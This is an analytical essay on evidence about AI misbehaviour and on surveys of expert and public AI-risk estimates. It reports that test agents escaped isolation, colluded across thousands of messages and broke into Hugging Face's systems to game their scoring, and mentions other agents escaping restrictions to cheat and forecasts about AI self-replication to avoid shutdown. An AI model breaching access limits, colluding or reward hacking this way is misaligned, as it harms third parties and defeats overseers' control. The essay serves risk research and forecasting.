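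Misbehaviour was so rare that the first versions of the tests typically produced none, and the researchers had to change the situations to get any. Such changes can create a false result. If researchers adjust a threatening story until a model misbehaves and then remove the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat was irrelevant, because they had picked a version that happened to produce misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by making their adjustments on random combinations of features and models. The situations were still artificial, and some models said they thought they were being tested.

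Other researchers have tried to distinguish what AI systems can do from what they are inclined to do. *SchemeArena* (2026) treats as separate questions whether an agent schemes voluntarily, whether it can scheme with guidance, and whether its reasoning about scheming leads to action. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that experiments often show capability more than inclination, so it looks for incidents outside the laboratory.

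### The July 2026 attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Mistakes had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and these agents were looking for another way to get a passing score. METR concluded that they seemed mainly motivated to learn how the test was scored.

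Someone who shares Zador and LeCun's view can point out that the agents were apparently acting to get a good mark, not to gain power over people. Similarly, a student who breaks into an office to read the marking scheme isn't trying to take over the school. METR's account of the motive doesn't require a survival instinct, and the obvious remedies are tasks that can be completed, better isolation and training that doesn't reward cheating.

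Someone who shares Bostrom's view can accept all of that and still count the attack as support. The agents wanted good marks, and they broke into another company's systems because this seemed useful, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. On this view, their goal is alarming because it is so ordinary. The attack is better evidence for this argument than for a general drive to dominate, but it falls far short of showing that AI will permanently disempower people.

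Some of the behaviour fits neither picture well. Agents sometimes risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is odd if each cared only about its own score. They may have been imitating human teamwork or treating beating the scorer as a shared task. Hundreds of separate agents also pursued a common project for days, so it is less reassuring than Boudry suggests that such systems are short-lived and have no lasting self.

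Some of the criticisms in *Lessons from a Chimp* don't apply to the attack. Nobody wrote a story to tempt the agents into attacking Hugging Face, the victim was real, and the evidence covers hundreds of agents. But there was no control group. The agents were also already working on hacking tasks, so going too far was a smaller step for them than it would be for an assistant that sorts email. And METR inferred their motive partly from their written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused their actions.

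The investigation also had limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Before the investigation's findings appeared, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had said the attack aimed to steal the test's solutions, so the accepted account of the motive has already changed once.

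It is also hard to say how common the inclination was. About 58% of the agents that used the message board joined the attack, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. They may have been unwilling, or they may not have found it. At least one agent saw what was happening, called it malicious and declined to take part, according to an excerpt that a commenter quoted under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong.

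The Decoder reports that Anthropic disclosed other incidents like the attack, in which agents escaped their restrictions to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. The repeated cheating suggests that agents often do this to raise their scores. But companies watch agents especially closely during tests, so they may more easily miss other kinds of overreach.

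A safe simulation could help to show whether agents get around their restrictions to raise their score or because of a more general tendency to seek power. Researchers could give agents impossible tasks and tell half of them that reporting a task as impossible earns full marks. If the agents who were told this stop trying to get around their restrictions, the others were probably after the score. If the agents who were told this keep collecting access that can't help with any of their tasks, a general tendency to seek power would be a much better explanation.

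## Public and expert estimates of AI risk

What AI systems are inclined to do is only one part of a forecast of the harm they might cause. The other part is how capable they become, and when. The two combine like this:

risk by a given date = P(an AI is capable enough by then) × P(serious harm, given that capability)

Suppose Ana, who is well informed, puts these at 0.6 and 0.1. Ben has watched models fail at things people find easy, wrongly concludes that they are much further from dangerous capability than they are, and halves the first number. Carl makes Ben's mistake and also doubles the second number, because he assumes a clever machine would want to rule, as an ambitious person might.

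| | Capable by the date | Serious harm if capable | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3% |
| Carl | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6% |

Carl's two errors cancel, so anyone who compared only the final figures would think he agreed with Ana. Once a capable AI existed, though, Ana's estimate would rise to 10% and Carl's to 20%. Until then, Carl would also overestimate how much time people have to prepare.

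The same kinds of error can shift either number in the opposite direction. Someone who sees a chatbot pass a bar exam and assumes it can do everything a lawyer does will put the first number too high. Someone who trusts a machine to have ordinary human decency, or who watches only for malice, may put the second number too low. So even if we knew a forecaster thought of machines in human terms, we wouldn't know whether her estimate was too high or too low.

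The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has asked for something close to this split. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

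| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If the two scenarios were equally likely and nothing in between could happen, the risk by 2100 would be 6% on these figures. Someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance would get 4%. Halving the chance of rapid progress lowers the risk by only a third because slow progress also carries some risk.

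In their written reasons, the panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress is more dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. A forecaster who misjudges when AI will become capable may therefore also misjudge how much harm it will do, even without any mistaken belief about machines' goals.

### What surveys ask

YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity, and 63% said the same about AI escaping human control.

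LEAP's public group seems calmer. Its members gave a 35% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The two surveys asked different people different kinds of question, so their results needn't conflict, though it would be odd for one person to think extinction likely and a much smaller disaster unlikely. YouGov's question, as reported, had no date, and someone who thinks a 10% chance of extinction is terrifyingly high might well choose "somewhat likely". LEAP asked for a number, and its public group consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier research, weighted to match the US population.

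Within LEAP, the public expects slower progress than experts do, but also worse results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports these answers from April and May 2026:

| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year when AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
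| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 42.0% | 57.5% | 69.8% |

This looks a little like Carl, but the resemblance is only weak evidence that the public makes his mistakes. The question about the US covers everything AI might do, including its effects on work and friendship. People could expect bad results for reasons that don't depend on beliefs about what machines want, such as fear for their jobs, distrust of AI companies or dislike of the politicians who would regulate them.

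Media coverage is another possible cause. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), the dispute caught the attention of many non-experts. The dispute can't have affected a poll taken eleven months earlier, but older news stories and films could have.

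AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In its fourth round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, researchers estimated the chance that future advances in AI would lead to human extinction or to "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports a median estimate of 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

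AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less in those venues.

Estimates of extinction risk from AI can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience whose median answer before a talk was in the 40–60% range. The median was 5% when the 2023 AI Impacts survey asked researchers nearly the same question. The gap is presumably due in part to worried people being more likely to attend a talk on extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with current and former AI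 company staff, in which Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about half and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. The interviewers found these people through their own contacts and admit that they aren't representative. It's unclear whether the AI Impacts survey overstates or understates researchers' concern. Worried researchers may be more likely to reply, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

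Estimates depend just as much on how a catastrophe is defined. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. LEAP's median expert gave at most a 1% chance by the same date, but for a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people or more. The 24 risks also include false information and the concentration of power, which people can bring about with an obedient AI, so an expert can give a high estimate without supposing that machines want anything.

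Small changes in wording also affect estimates of the first factor. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave 2042 as the median date by which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Occupations are made of tasks, so the second date should hardly be later than the first. The 56-year gap between answers to such similar questions is a reason not to read much into the five-year shift in the 2042 date since 2023, or assume that it explains why the median risk doubled.

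In a question quoted in Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, AI Impacts also asked respondents to assume that human-level AI will exist and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. This removes disagreement about whether such an AI will arrive, but the answers still combine accidents, misuse and machines that pursue their own goals.

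Support for slowing AI down is an even less direct measure. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Someone who puts the risk at 2% might agree if she thinks a delay would have few downsides.

### Telling people that an AI is autonomous

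In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing people's beliefs about machine minds makes them more afraid. They ran four experiments with 2,702 Americans, who read about an invented office assistant called Corion. The autonomous Corion switches itself on when a breeze cools the room, then decides to drop its calculations and read about wind. The sentient Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze. Participants then rated, among other things, how harmful AI in general might be to people now and in the future.

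| Experiment | People | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm (*d*) | Effect of sentience on perceived harm (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | About 0.24 | No clear effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | About 0.11 | No clear effect |

The descriptions greatly changed people's view of Corion. In the first experiment, its rated autonomy rose from 12 to 75 out of 100. But perceived harm from AI rose by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. One reason may be that people read about a single assistant but answered about all AI.

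Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, people's politics, job fears and trust in companies should have been about the same in each group. These factors can explain why someone was already worried about AI, but they are poor explanations for the difference autonomy made.

People have good reason to worry more about a machine that sets its own goals, since its owner has less control over it. The result for sentience looks more like a mistake. In the second experiment, people who read only that Corion had feelings also rated it as much more autonomous, although enjoying a breeze doesn't imply an ability to choose goals. Feelings and independence go together in people, so participants may have assumed that they also do in machines. When Pauketat and colleagues described both traits explicitly in the later experiments, sentience no longer increased perceived harm. They suggest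 that sentience had seemed threatening because it brought autonomy to mind, but they also note that ChatGPT appeared between the second and third experiments.

Autonomy had no effect on support for banning advanced kinds of AI in any of the experiments. Sentience raised support in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and made no difference in the fourth. So a belief that makes people more fearful may not change what they want governments to do.

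None of the descriptions said that Corion wanted power, and nobody estimated the probability of a catastrophe. The experiments show that a belief about an AI's mind can affect fear of it, but they don't test the effect of projecting a motive onto the AI, which doubled Carl's second number.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, and interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They describe three debates through which people make sense of AI: whether its abilities are designed or emerge from training at a large scale, whether it is a tool or something more like a humanlike mind, and how to use it, especially whether to slow it down. Someone could see AI as a mere tool and still want to slow it down, because a tool can be misused. The research was meant to build a theory from what people wrote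 and said, so we can't tell from it whether changing a person's view of what AI is would change how much risk she sees.

### Whether experts underestimate progress

The best evidence of expert error concerns the first factor. In late 2025, LEAP asked experts how well the best AI would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

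That result is weak evidence because the set had only 15 problems. A score of 33% is five problems solved, and 14% is about two. A reader of the report pointed out that earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would by chance solve five or more of 15 about one time in 20.

The Institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began. In May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

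These underestimates could come from human projection, the expectation that tasks hard for people are also hard for machines, or from a general habit of expecting slow change. Someone who projects should underestimate AI on tasks that are hard for people and overestimate it on tasks that are easy for them. A cautious forecaster should underestimate progress on both kinds of task, and probably on trends unrelated to AI, such as the falling price of batteries. Most of the benchmarks in question are hard for people, so underestimates on them fit either explanation.

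The superforecasters' good records don't settle who is right about risk either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought experts and superforecasters together in a tournament on threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the two groups had been about equally accurate on them, according to the Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether people who predict the next few years well hold different views on long-term risk.

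Underestimating AI progress matters a great deal for a forecast about 2030, but much less for one about 2100. If a forecaster already gives capable AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, raising that to 100% increases her risk estimate by only a ninth, say from 9% to 10%. Any large disagreement about risk over the whole century must therefore have another cause.

### Why experts disagree about harm

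In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who weren't. The worried group consisted of experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks, the groups read, debated and looked for the sources of their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives their median answers at the end:

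| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Dividing the second row by the first gives a rough chance of catastrophe if such an AI exists, about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. On this definition of "capable", almost all of their disagreement is about the second factor.

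With a stricter definition, much of the disagreement moves back to the first question. The sceptics didn't expect AI to replace people as the main force in the world for another four centuries. Some thought that an AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that many uncommon tasks would still need people. Forecasters can therefore seem to disagree about what goals machines will have when they actually disagree about which abilities would make a machine dangerous.

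Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone doesn't explain their disagreement. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried group 31, yet the sceptics' median risk estimate moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. One of the best questions they found that could be resolved by 2030 was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Institute expected that settling one such question would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

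The groups also had different assumptions about the world. The worried group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out. Like the comparison with gorillas, this is little evidence of how likely a conflict between AI and people is, so anyone who relied on it alone could overestimate the second factor. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which would lower their estimate of the likelihood of any unprecedented disaster, whatever they thought about machines.

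The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. A commenter under the post suggested that the groups may not think differently, since someone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that it never has. Another commenter replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one hadn't persuaded people chosen for their accuracy. Both could be right, but the project didn't test whether changing people's way of reasoning or their belief in the species comparison would change their estimates, and the groups differed in too many other ways to show which difference mattered.

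In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) looked more directly at what experts believe about AI itself. He surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, about a tenth of those he contacted, and found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always turn off. Others saw future AI as an agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. People with the first view tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated.

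Many respondents didn't know the arguments for worrying. Only 21% knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer.

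Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. Concern could also lead to familiarity, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, know the terms and tend to be worried, so they may account for some of the correlation.

He did run a small experiment in which respondents read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology and one was an ordinary news story about AI. Views shifted slightly towards concern, but not clearly, and the warnings shifted them no more than the news story did. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed any effect that wasn't large. Learning the arguments may still make a difference, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that ignorance of them explains much of the scepticism.

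One of his results shows how hard it is to detect projection in a survey. Although 63% of respondents hardly knew about instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that drives to survive and gain control would emerge in advanced AI. So at least one in seven expected the drives while hardly knowing the usual argument for them. They may have been projecting an animal's will to live onto machines, or worked out for themselves that a machine can't finish its task if someone turns it off, and either would have led them to agree.

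*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that only about half of the variation in experts' answers came from disagreement between them. The rest was each expert's own uncertainty. Even a bias that varied widely between experts could therefore explain at most about half of this variation. A bias that all experts shared would be harder to detect, because it would move every forecast in the same direction and cause no disagreement.

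### Measuring bias and risk in the same people

None of these studies measured both anthropocentric bias and risk estimates in the same experts. The surveys of risk didn't test for bias, and the experiments on projection had no questions about catastrophe. Field's study came closest, but the belief it measured, that AI is a tool, is a bias only if the evidence is against it. It is still a guess that judging machines by human standards makes experts either too calm or too worried about AI.

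Researchers could test the first factor by asking experts to predict which of a hundred varied tasks a current model will fail. The answers would show how much each expert projects human difficulty onto the model. The experts would then estimate the two factors separately, and do so again after a randomly chosen half had seen the model's real results. If only that half changed the date by which they expect dangerous capability, and those who projected most changed it most, projection had probably been distorting their estimates. Asking the same experts to forecast battery prices would help distinguish projection from general caution.

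The second factor is harder, because nobody can show experts the true motives of a future AI. But before asking experts for a number, researchers could ask them to explain how a capable AI would come to cause harm, or why it wouldn't. Some would describe a machine that resents people, or one that is too wise to hurt them. Researchers could then give a random half of the experts the best arguments against expecting human motives in a machine. If estimates based on resentment fell and those based on wisdom rose, while estimates based on misuse stayed the same, then beliefs about machine minds had been affecting the second factor.
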